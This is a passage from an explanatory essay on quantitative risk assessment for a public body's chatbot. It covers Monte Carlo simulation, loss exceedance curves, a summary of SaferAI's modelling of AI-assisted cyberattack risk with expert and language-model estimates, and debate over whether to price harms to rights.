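The April test's 60% success rate was a single figure. Suppose the body now thinks the test prevents somewhere between 30% and 80% of cases of risk C, which is roughly the uncertainty that would remain if it had planted 20 faults and caught 11. With the chance of a fault at 90% and the loss at £5 million, the results are:

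| Share of cases prevented | Residual chance | Residual expected loss | Score by fresh rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | £3.15m | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 60% | 36% | £1.8m | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 80% | 18% | £900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Risk A scores 10, so the scores don't show whether A or C should come first, but the expected losses do. Even under the most optimistic assumption about the test, C is expected to cost claimants 20 times as much as A, and more than either B or the carers' risk. The body can therefore rank C first without knowing exactly how well the test works.

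The chance and the loss are uncertain too. Suppose the assessors put the chance of a fault between 80% and 100% and the loss between £3 million and £7 million. Multiplying the most favourable values gives £480,000, and multiplying the least favourable gives £4.9 million. That range is wider than it needs to be, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be at their extremes together.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing one value at random from each range, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three quantities are independent, 90% of the results fall between about £900,000 and £3.6 million, with an average of about £2 million. Fewer than 1% fall below £600,000, the figure for the carers' risk. If the quantities are related, the range of results can change. For instance, a complicated new rule might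 make a fault both more likely and harder to catch, which would widen the range.

In the simulation, the estimated share of faults that get past the test varies by a factor of 3.5, the estimated loss by 2.3 and the estimated chance of a fault by only 1.25. Planting more faults would therefore narrow the range of results more than studying how often the rules change.

Although the expected loss is £2 million a year, pensioners will lose either nothing or at least £3 million in any given year. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any particular amount. For C with the April test, there is about a 40% chance of losing at least £3 million, 20% of losing at least £5 million and 10% of losing at least £6 million. The body can compare these with the losses it is prepared to risk. If it accepts no more than a 10% chance of losing at least £3 million,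 the chance under C is about four times the limit.

### Estimating how much AI helps hackers

The research organisation SaferAI has tried this approach on a much harder problem. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated

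expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

first without useful AI and then with it. Every factor is a real quantity, so the multiplication is sound. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given success at the step before.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They considered AI systems that could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, which required 50 estimates each. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers. The simulation drew all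 its values from one expert at a time, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

Nine experts couldn't supply the thousands of estimates needed, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts and estimated the effects of AI across all nine scenarios. A human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

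Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI as it stood in October 2025. It rose further with AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, which is probably closer to what AI can do now. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model reasoned that AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, but Murray and colleagues also found a fault in the estimates. The model often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, even one. Their formula for the average of an unbounded quantity shows why this matters:

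average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the damage from an attack is between $1 million and $100 million, and most likely $5 million. The expected damage is then about $20 million. If an estimator narrows the range to between $2 million and $10 million but leaves the most likely value at $5 million, the expected damage falls by almost three-quarters, to $5.3 million.

The human experts made mistakes too. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Some gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others were just as confident as when they agreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics can see which estimate they disagree with, which they couldn't do with a rating of "high".

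### The dispute over numbers

The most common objection to quantification is that there is too little data. Data for the cyberattack models is scarce, for example, because hackers rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. But an assessor who calls the carers' risk "rare" relies on the same evidence as one who puts it between 0.5% and 10%. The range also shows how uncertain the estimate is, and Krisper points out that a level doesn't.

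Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than a coin flip when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so ratings are also not a safe fallback when data run out. Analysts with numbers can look for this correlation and correct for it, though they need enough cases to detect it.

Douglas Hubbard, who has written several books on measuring uncertain things, argues that an organisation should judge a method by its performance. In Krisper's account, Hubbard suspects that discussing risks often makes people feel better without improving how they manage them, and recommends giving them frequent feedback on their estimates. Such feedback helps much more with risk A than with the rare carers' risk. Krisper concedes that slow feedback, forgotten risks and arbitrary limits on what is acceptable are problems for quantitative methods too. The paper reports no trial in which teams using numbers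 made better decisions than teams using ratings.

Critics also object that numbers look more precise than they are. That is a fair criticism of a residual loss of "£1,863,000", but much less so of "£0.9 million to £3.6 million". Wisakanto and colleagues defend their wide bands in a similar way, arguing that an order-of-magnitude estimate with documented reasons is more useful than an unexamined intuition. They accept that people struggle to tell small probabilities apart and that two teams may reach different answers. A range can also be falsely precise if the assessors who supplied it are overconfident, so the body should check how often the true value falls within their ranges.

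The objection about rights is the strongest, because better data wouldn't resolve it. When harms are combined into an expected loss, enough small savings can outweigh a grave injustice to a few people, which is a large part of Mantelero's case for rating each right separately. Quantitative methods often make such trade-offs implicitly. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, although they recognise that cyberattacks can kill. The table used by Wisakanto and colleagues equates each death with $10 million of damage at its first three severity levels.

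Krisper's case for measurement doesn't resolve the objection to pricing harms, since his examples mostly concern money and spilled oil. But the body can measure how often a harm occurs without pricing it. It can set a limit on how much more often the chatbot misleads people who write in a second language, and refuse to launch it if it exceeds that limit, however much money it saves everyone else.

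### Choosing a method for the decision

A decision table is enough for screening, when the body only needs to know which risks deserve a closer look. Sending a harmless risk for further study usually matters little at this stage, so the table should be strict about severity. Any harm at level 5 should go forward, however unlikely it seems, because the lowest likelihood band provides so little information. Harms to rights should have their own rows.

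When the body compares how much its options would achieve, half powers of ten are enough to separate those that differ greatly, and ranges are worth the effort for the rest. Suppose tracing and repaying pensioners would recover 50% to 70% of their losses. With the chance and the loss from C's original estimate, this would save them £2.25 million to £3.15 million a year, compared with £1.35 million to £3.6 million for the April test. The test might be better or worse, so the body could choose repayment for its higher minimum or plant more faults before deciding. If it simulates the comparison, it should use the same random draw of the chance and the loss for both options, because both would deal with the same fault.

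Accepting a severe risk requires the most evidence, and the decision should not rely on the average. If the carers' risk has a 0.5% to 10% chance of occurring, its expected loss is between £100,000 and £2 million a year. The director should see that range, the £20 million loss behind it, and that 1,000 carers would each owe £20,000. If nobody can narrow the range, the director should decide as if the chance were 10%, or look for a measure that works whatever the chance is. For example, the body could promise, if the law allows, never to reclaim money that someone received because of the chatbot's advice. The carers would then owe nothing, and the body would bear the cost of its mistake.
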